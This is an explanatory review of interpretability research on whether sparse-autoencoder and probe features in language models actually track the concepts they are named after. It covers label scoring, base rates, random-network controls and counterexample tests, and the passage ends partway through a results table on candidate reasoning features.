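# Do AI features refer to the concepts they are named after? Evidence from activations, interventions and training data

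## What a feature label claims

A feature label is a short description in ordinary language, such as "deception" or "causation", that researchers attach to some measurable part of an AI model. Researchers need labels because a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers, and nobody assigned meanings to those numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of such models, look for patterns in the numbers that seem to go with a familiar idea, and name each pattern after that idea. The name is a hypothesis that may be right in one sense and wrong in another, and different experiments test different senses.

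### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the list has 768 entries, so an activation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

A neuron is a single entry in such a list, and one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over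 many neurons, with overlap between them. If so, a better unit than the neuron is a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. A feature is a neuron or direction that researchers treat as one unit that may stand for something. It fires on a token when its strength there is above zero, and this strength is also called an activation.

The common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few ingredients at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They wrote the rebuilt activation as

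$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature fires, and $b$ is a constant offset. The strengths come from an encoder, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ for each feature and replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

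$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\,\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as features fire more strongly, so training pushes the SAE to represent each token with only a few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the length of the direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the rebuilt activation. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token.

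The largest of Anthropic's three SAEs had a dictionary of about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 fired on any one token, and the activations rebuilt from them captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals. Roughly 65 percent of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

Neither term of the objective measures whether features match human concepts. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that the two terms compete and that the loss can fall while the features become less conceptually coherent. Many different dictionaries can also do about equally well on the objective. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights, for *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. With dictionaries of 131,000 features on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features recurred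 from one run to another. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space but should not be treated as the list of features the model actually uses. A feature labeled "causation" is therefore primarily a feature of one SAE.

### Two routes to a named feature

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, separate work in which concepts are outputs from work in which they are inputs. When concepts are outputs, researchers start with a feature. They run a large amount of text through the model, sort it by how strongly the feature fires, and look for what the top texts have in common. Templeton and colleagues took their published examples from the 20 texts that activated each feature most, and one feature was named "Golden Gate Bridge" this way. When there are millions of features, a language model usually names them. Feldhus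 and Kopf trace this practice to a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote a description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

When concepts are inputs, a researcher starts with a named concept, collects examples with and without it, records the model's activations on both, and fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The probe usually computes $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where $x$ is the activation vector and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The fitted weights $w$ give a direction, which is named after the concept.

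Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, built a probe of this kind for causation. They used CLadder, a benchmark of short stories with Yes/No questions about what causes what. They fitted the probe on stories that agree with common sense, then tested it, without further training, on 80 stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On every model, the probe recovered the answer the story supported at least 96.9 percent of the time. The models' own Yes/No answers were right between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time.

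A label from the first route is a guess made afterwards from a small sample of extreme examples. The second route can also produce a misleading label, because the fitting procedure will use whatever separates the two sets of examples, and that may not be what the researcher had in mind when sorting them.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who labels a feature "causation" may be making any of four claims. The firing claim is that the feature fires when causation is present in the text. The influence claim is that changing the feature changes what the model writes about causes. The use claim is that the model uses the feature as causation in its own computation. The origin claim is that instances of causation in the training data formed the feature.

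The claim that a feature fires for a concept has two parts. The feature is specific if the concept is present whenever it fires, and sensitive if it fires whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having another Claude model grade how well each text matched the label. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way.

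Their code-error feature both responded to bugs and affected the model's output. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose, and it also fired on division by zero. The team pointed out that these tests showed only that the feature responded to bugs. They then steered the model, setting the feature's strength by hand while the model ran. When they set it high, the model produced an error message for correct code. But in Pythia-70M, a small research model, Solinsky and Pakhomov found more features that marked plural nouns than features that changed the verb when edited. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, got a similar result from models trained on artificial grammars: some features tracked a property of the input but had no causal effect on the model's computation.

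Showing that a direction influences the output does not establish that the model uses that direction either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with an activation of three numbers. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The rest of the model ignores the first number and outputs the sum of the second and third. The second number is normally 0, so only the third carries the difference between A and B to the output. Suppose we copy A's component along a direction made of equal parts of the first two numbers into B. B becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output changes from 0 to 1, matching A's. The edit works because it uses the first number, which the model ignores, to change the second, while the third stays at 0.

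Conversely, a direction can take part in a model's computation without determining the answer. Ding and Zhang deleted their causal direction from a model in Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and compared its next-token predictions on 30 questions and their reversed versions. The difference between the paired predictions shrank by 96.3 percent, while deleting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Yet pushing the activation along the causal direction changed Yes/No accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying in the whole activation from a matched commonsense story corrected 57.1 percent of 42 wrong answers.

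None of these experiments examined the training data, so none is evidence of a feature's origin. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a control in which researchers trained SAEs on networks with randomised weights, and in several settings the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. A randomised network has not learned from any text, so a good score for its features cannot be the result of training the network on examples of a concept.

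Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify claims using a ladder from causal inference. Its rungs are association, intervention, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next rung up. Showing that a label predicts when a feature fires on unseen text therefore supports only a claim about association, however accurate the predictions are. They checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. However, they inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the count reflects wording more than error.

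### What "causation" could refer to

Even the claim that a feature fires on a concept is ambiguous until someone defines the concept. Here are some short texts and four things a "causation" feature might be tracking.

| Text | The word "because" | Causal phrasing | An explanation | A cause and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe burst because the water in it froze. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
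| The frost led to a burst pipe. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Because" has seven letters. | yes | no | no | no |
| Why is 17 prime? No smaller number above 1 divides it. | no | no | yes | no |
| The water froze overnight. By morning the pipe had burst. | no | no | implied | yes |

If a feature's top texts all resemble the first row, they can't be used to choose between the columns. Such texts are common in English. *Let's be explicit about that* (2021) cites an earlier finding that, where a connective joins two statements, the connective alone identifies the relation between them more than 94 percent of the time. A feature that tracked only connectives would therefore usually seem to track the relations themselves. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a benchmark for tracking how the parts of a text relate, includes cases that would show the difference. "Because" can mark an explanation as well as a cause,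 and one passage presents the end of the sisal boom as the cause of the city of Mérida's slowdown without using a connective.

Shared vocabulary is another candidate. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) reports that language models tend to classify one statement as explaining another when they share words or topics, whether or not the two are causally related. Larger models were better at identifying valid explanations but also more prone to this mistake.

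Ding and Zhang tested several rival interpretations, with mixed results. With an early set of templates, their probe classified as causal all 20 items in which two events merely shared a common cause, and 55 percent of those in which the events were only correlated. They then wrote six better-separated families of items, including one where the wording asserts a cause that the evidence contradicts. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe got every item right. But when they fitted the probe without the two hardest families, its accuracy on the direct causes in those families fell to 8.3 percent, and a probe fitted on one template averaged 67.2 percent on others. Their direction tracks much more than the word "because", but it still depends on how the question is written.

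"An actual cause" could mean a relation that holds in the world or one that the text asserts. The probe tracks at most the second, since it followed the story in which smoking prevents cancer. The choice of referent also determines what counts as a mistake. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises the philosopher Harding as requiring that a representation carry information about its object, that the model use it, and that it be capable of misrepresenting. Firing on the third row of the table is an error if the feature stands for causation, but correct if it stands for a word.

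### Four bodies of data

A feature label depends on four sets of data and can fail because of any of them. The model learned from its training data. The SAE learned its dictionary from the model's activations on a second collection of text, often different from the training data. The label-writer looked at the texts in a third collection that activated the feature most strongly or, for a probe, at labelled examples. The tester checked the label on a fourth collection.

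Feldhus and Kopf observe that a model probably cannot represent a concept that is absent from its training data, though someone labeling its features can still use the word for it. The SAE's own training data determines which features it finds, so a concept missing from its dictionary may still be present in the model. The forum report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines the refusal direction in a small Qwen chat model, which earlier work had linked to the model refusing requests. SAEs trained on web text could not reconstruct that direction from a few interpretable features, but an SAE trained on chat data did better.

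A feature's label can depend on which texts the label-writer examines. The classic example is neuron 221 in BERT's final layer, described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). In a dataset of Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were descriptions of historical events that opened with a date. In novels, they described people pulling objects such as documents and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and coats. Each set would have justified a confident label. The team also had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators agreed on a pattern in 80 percent of the sets made from a neuron's top sentences, 82 percent of those made from a random direction's top sentences, and only 14 percent of those made from random sentences. A clear theme in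 a neuron's top sentences is therefore little evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than a random direction.

The tester's data is a problem mainly when it is not independent of the other data. Templeton and colleagues scored specificity on about 1,000 activations per feature from the SAE's own training set. The top texts also came from that set, so three of the four bodies of data were one collection, and any quirk in it would have gone unnoticed at all three stages. They also tried some data from outside the set. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, though the SAE had trained only on text.

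### Grades of evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 SAE studies, grade evidence separately for each kind of claim. A description of a feature has weak support if it rests only on selected activating texts, as each reading of neuron 221 did. Support is moderate if the description predicts whether the feature fires on unseen texts with and without the concept. Support is stronger if the tests include counterexamples and hard negatives (texts that resemble examples of the concept but lack it), and if the description fits this feature better than it fits similar features.

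Evidence that a feature can predict or diagnose something has its own scale. A correlation in the training data is weak evidence, and good results on held-out data against a relevant baseline are moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires tests of generalisation and calibration, comparisons with rival methods given the same supervision, and checks for confounding and data leakage.

The claim of use is that a feature plays a mechanistic role in the model. The survey rates the evidence for this as weak if it shows only that features fire together, or that behaviour changes in an experiment without adequate controls. A targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence, and the toy example above explains why it rates no higher. Strong evidence requires changing the meaning of the input, controlling for the SAE's reconstruction error, and testing other pathways that could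 have carried the effect. The claim of influence is that intervening on the feature controls the model's behaviour. A few chosen successes are weak evidence for this. The evidence is moderate if the intervention beats a baseline and the researchers have checked its effect on other abilities. Strong evidence requires comparison with fairly matched competing methods, and evidence on robustness, side effects and persistence.

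The survey has no scale for a feature's origin. A feature could receive the stronger grade for both its description and its mechanistic role, even if it began during training as a response to the word "because".

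## Predicting when a feature fires

The most common test of a label is whether someone who knows it can predict which texts will make the feature fire. This tests only the claim about when the feature fires. Researchers can run it on millions of features because language models can do both the labeling and the checking.

### How label scoring works

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical version of this test. They ran ten million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each SAE feature fired. They then gave another language model, the explainer, 40 short excerpts in which one feature fired, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked it to describe the feature briefly. A third model role, the scorer, was also filled by a language model, which used the description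 to pick out which of a new set of excerpts made the feature fire. The scorer did not see the activations for the new excerpts, so it could beat chance only if the description was informative.

The design comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Their method is known as simulation scoring. GPT-4 read a label and guessed how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the guesses $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

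$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. OpenAI wrote in its announcement (reposted by AI Singapore, 2024) that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. A year after the announcement, Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as labels written by a human.

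Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, the research group behind the newer pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own. Because of the expense, researchers usually scored each label on a small number of excerpts and favoured those where the feature fired strongly, so a label could score well without being tested on much text where the feature did not fire.

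Paulo and colleagues replaced the token-by-token guesses with yes-or-no questions. In detection scoring, the scorer reads whole excerpts and picks those that make the feature fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether the feature fires on them. Their example is a feature labeled as firing on American football positions, especially tight end. For detection, the scorer should accept an excerpt about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. For fuzzing, it should accept marks around "tight end" and reject marks around "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches.

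A gap between the fuzzing and detection scores can show that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "because" only where the word introduces a physical cause, and its label is "the word because". The scorer will get the marks right, so the fuzzing score will be high. But it will also accept excerpts where "because" introduces a reason or a proof, which will lower the detection score. When human raters judged how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 excerpts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

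Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DECODE* that when language models both write and grade the labels, nobody may notice the errors they share. A single low score also doesn't show whether the label is bad or the feature has no coherent meaning. Their system has three models label each feature, scores the labels with three metrics, and directs human reviewers to the cases most worth checking. They do not treat agreement between models as proof that a label is correct, since models can share a bias.

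### Precision, sensitivity and base rates

Precision measures specificity as the share of a feature's firings that fall on the concept. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) required both precision and sensitivity, treating a label as the claim that a neuron fires on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. By that standard, even GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates.

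Precision depends on how common the concept is, but the usual test sets don't show this. If 1 passage in 1,000 is deceptive, a feature that fires on 90 percent of deceptive passages and 2 percent of all others has a precision of about 4 percent.

| | Firings on deceptive passages | Firings on other passages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set of 1,000 passages | 450 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 97.8% |
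| 100,000 passages of natural text | 90 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 | 4.3% |

The feature is the same in both rows. On the balanced set it classifies 94 percent of passages correctly and looks excellent. In natural text, about 96 percent of its firings are false alarms. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the proportion of passages that contain the concept, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

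The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.09 percent, or 1 passage in 1,100, for even half of the firings to be on deception. A small test set can't measure a rate that low. With 50 honest passages, even the original feature has a 36 percent chance of producing no false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to label scoring, where the rare event is the feature firing. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 excerpts that activated the feature and 100 that did not, although they say that less than 0.01 percent of ordinary text activates a given feature. Suppose a scorer using the label accepts 90 percent of activating excerpts and wrongly accepts 2 percent of the rest. It would score 94 percent on this test. But if 1 excerpt in 10,000 activates the feature in ordinary text, only about 1 in 220 of the excerpts the scorer accepts would activate it, so the label would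 describe something far broader than what the feature responds to.

Sensitivity is also hard to test, because nobody has a list of the texts on which a feature should fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1-mini write such texts. For each feature, they showed the model 15 excerpts that made the feature fire and asked for ten new texts with the same property. The feature's sensitivity was the fraction of new texts on which it fired. The procedure uses no label, so a bad label cannot lower the score.

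The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Most did well, but of the 1,347 that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard label test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the generated texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The texts might have failed to express the concept, so the team ran a blind check. Human annotators rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real activating excerpts, and gave the same rating to 83 percent of the real excerpts.

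Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to fire where a narrower one such as "algebra" does. A larger dictionary presumably has more of the narrow features that can cause absorption.

These figures probably make SAEs look better than they are. The team excluded rare features and features that stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened, which removed 79 percent of the sample at the million-feature size. The test also measures only whether a feature fires on texts like those that already activate it. If all 15 excerpts for a "deception" feature came from detective stories, the feature could get a perfect score and still fail to fire on a fraudulent invoice.

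*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports four measures side by side, so that readers can see a bad result on one even when another is good. Clarity measures how well the feature's activations separate texts that a language model wrote from the label from random natural text. Its formula is $|2P(a_c > a_n) - 1|$, where $P(a_c > a_n)$ is the chance that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than one without it. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts that a model has rated for the presence of the concept, comparing those that clearly have it with those that clearly lack it. Purity uses the same rated texts, but is the average precision over all possible thresholds for counting the feature as active. Faithfulness concerns the model's output.

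One of their features fired on the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Texts written from that label did not reliably activate the feature, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high. Another feature fired strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words, which lowered clarity and purity. The team then selected the top 10% of published labels for Llama 3.1 8B by simulation score. These were only marginally better than the full set on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. This may be because the model that wrote the labels had been fine-tuned on descriptions chosen for their simulation scores.

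### How the choice of text changes the label

All these scores depend on the texts given to the explainer and the scorer. Neuron 221 in BERT, which seemed to mean something different in each of three datasets, was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

They traced this partly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a theme, even if the direction is unrelated to that theme.

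A direction that represents a concept in general should track it in every collection of text. As a rough check, the team looked at whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 27 percent of word–neuron pairs in novels and 22.7 percent in Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4 percent in both.

A more varied corpus may help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, to study neurons that promote one particular next word. These neurons should behave more consistently than the neurons in BERT. Each neuron's top texts came from at least two of the datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron fires most strongly in only one kind of text.

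SAE features may also be less vulnerable than neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored much higher than labels for neurons, and that the scores were similar whether or not the texts came from the SAE's training data. But the labels may still differ between corpora even when the scores are similar. Each of the three labels for neuron 221, for example, might have scored well on the corpus that produced it. A researcher can expose the problem only by writing the label from one corpus and testing it on another.

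The corpus even determines which features can be labeled. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features, 15 percent of the features never fired in Paulo and colleagues' ten million tokens of web text. On The Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, 1 percent never fired.

The choice of excerpts within a corpus also matters, both for writing labels and for testing them. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the excerpts where a feature fired most strongly, the labels were concise and good at ruling out text where the feature did not fire, but they missed many of its weaker firings. Excerpts from the whole range of strengths produced labels that covered more of the firings but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A test that uses only strong activations would favour the narrow labels, because it leaves out the weaker firings they miss.

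The other choice is which non-firing texts to include. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows (2025) made artificial features with known labels and searched automatically for the word that best predicted each one. For a feature that fired on mammals, the search returned "animal". Their sample contained few animals other than mammals, so the broader word was almost as accurate. When they added more non-mammal animals, the search returned "mamm", a fragment of the right word. A sample with few lies that are not also crimes, or few causes stated without "because", could mislead an explainer in the same way.

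### Random networks and random SAEs

The control experiment with randomised networks mentioned earlier comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to versions with random weights. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input and output. As a negative control, they also gave a trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared, even if the same token had appeared before.

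They trained SAEs on all of these, sampled 100 features from each, and scored the labels by fuzzing. Each score is the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the negative control stayed near 0.5.

The structure probably comes from the text. Suppose the activation entering a layer is a sum of a few directions out of many, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$, even a random one, gives $Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$, which is again a sum of a few directions out of many. An SAE can find those directions even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues showed in toy experiments that random networks can preserve such structure and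 perhaps strengthen it, but they did not establish which effect matters in language models.

The result means that a good label score is not evidence of a feature's origin, but it does not show that the label is wrong. If a feature in a random network fires only on the word "because", then "the word because" is an accurate label for it. The result also does not show that trained models lack abstract features, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim this.

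Their own data point the other way. For each feature they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token $v$. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on one token only. In random networks it stayed low, which suggests features for single words. In trained networks it rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. Entropy alone is not evidence of abstraction, though, since the negative control had high entropy and near-chance labels. A feature needs both a wide spread and a label that predicts it.

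There is also evidence that label scores can distinguish trained models from random ones in some settings. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that found this for single-layer models, and in their own results the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models than for the largest. In another study they cite, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts, such as rare words, already appear sparsely in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not.

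In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. In one version, they fixed the directions in the decoder, the part that rebuilds the activation, at random values. In a second, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

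On Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini classified excerpts almost as accurately with labels from the soft-frozen SAE (0.88 on average) as with labels from the fully trained SAE (0.90). Some of the labels from the partly random SAEs were abstract, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

But "soft-frozen" directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point equals 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new one set by training. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder was also trained freely, and it determines when the feature fires, which is what label scoring tests.

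The version with the random encoder is therefore the fairest comparison for a firing claim. The gap was large, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still a substantial share for features with random weights, and it fits the finding that random directions in BERT have coherent top sentences. A researcher could make such an SAE look convincing by showing only its best examples. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves, and suggest that a new SAE design would have stronger evidence in its favour if it clearly beat the random versions.

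### Chance findings and repeated runs

Searching a large dictionary of features can turn up many matches by chance. Someone who tests 32,768 features for a link with deception, and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5 percent of the time, should expect about 1,600 hits even if no feature has any link. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they chose, for each of several concepts, the one feature that best separated texts with and without it. At one setting, the best features from an SAE with random decoder directions classified new texts with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as those from a fully trained SAE. Those from an SAE with a random encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

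Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrowed a remedy from statistics. For each feature he created a "knockoff", a decoy that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the thing under study, in this case whether a film review is positive. He fitted one classifier to the features and decoys together and computed $W_j$, the size of feature $j$'s weight minus the size of its decoy's. A feature with no real connection is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive values are flukes. He then chose the lowest threshold $t$ for which

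$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 10 percent if the decoys are good imitations. Of the 512 most active features in an SAE for Pythia-70M, 129 passed.

The test does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations, because a feature that reliably detects place names would also fail it. He also builds his decoys on the assumption that activations follow a bell curve, whereas most SAE features are at zero most of the time. Passing the test shows only that a feature is associated with sentiment. A feature for the word "awful" would pass, whether or not "negative sentiment" is the right name for it.

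Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they train the SAE again. Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting weights, and most features did not reappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. They paired each SAE's features one-to-one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, and counted the pairs that matched closely. In one SAE design for Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million.

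Label scores, by contrast, rose with more training data in some configurations and fell in others, and SAEs trained on little data often scored higher than the reference. A dictionary can therefore have a high average label score even if hardly any other run would reproduce it.

Defenders of SAEs can answer the low recurrence rates with work by Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues. In that work, the features that changed from run to run contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and lay within small subspaces that did recur. On this account, different runs find the same region of activation space but draw different axes through it. This supports claims about the region more than it supports naming one of the axes "deception".

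A feature that recurs across training runs is less likely to be an accident of one run, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence alone does not show that the feature has been interpreted correctly.

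## Counterexamples designed to break a label

Language models often use phrases such as "wait" and "first, I need to" when they write out their reasoning. A feature that responds only to those phrases would score well on ordinary test passages if it were labeled "reasoning". Similarly, a feature for the word "because" can be mistaken for one that tracks causation.

To tell it from a feature that responds to reasoning itself, a tester needs texts in which the cue and the concept come separately:

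| | Reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | Wait, 17 is odd, so it can't be the sum of two even numbers. | Wait here until the bus comes. |
| No "wait" | Two even numbers have an even sum, which rules out 17. | The bus comes at ten. |

The top-left and bottom-right texts can't show which label is right, because both labels imply the same prediction for them. If the cue and the concept agree in 98 percent of passages, a random test set of 200 will contain about four passages for which the predictions differ. A feature that detects only the word "wait" could get all four wrong and still score 98 percent as a reasoning feature. Testers therefore have to write or search for passages where the predictions differ.

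### Candidate reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, built such texts for features chosen in the way that earlier researchers had chosen their "reasoning features". They counted a feature as genuine only if it met three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: the feature fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
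- Non-spurious correlation: it does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style without changing the logic.

They took reasoning text from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text came from The Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

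$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{R}-\bar{a}_i^{NR}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\frac{(n_R-1)(s_i^{R})^2+(n_{NR}-1)(s_i^{NR})^2}{n_R+n_{NR}-2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $i$'s activation, and $n$ is the number of texts. $R$ and $NR$ mark reasoning and non-reasoning text. The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates. The team repeated this in 22 configurations, which covered six models and varied the layer, the collection of reasoning texts and, in two cases, the ranking method.

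In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, conventionally a medium to large effect. But the candidates were weak detectors of reasoning even before they were tested with counterexamples. For one Gemma 3 model, the team also ranked features by how often a reasoning text activates them more strongly than an ordinary text does. The top 100 averaged 66.7 percent, where guessing would give about 50. The candidates also varied with the collection of reasoning texts. Across six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, the two collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features, although a general reasoning feature should appear in both lists.

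### Inserting a few words

To test for spurious correlation, the researchers found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly in reasoning text. They inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary texts and measured how much the feature's activation rose, again using Cohen's $d$. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting short phrases, and kept the largest effect for each feature. These are some of the results for the mathematics collection, as percentages of the candidates:

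| Model and layer | Large effect ($d \ge 0.8$) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
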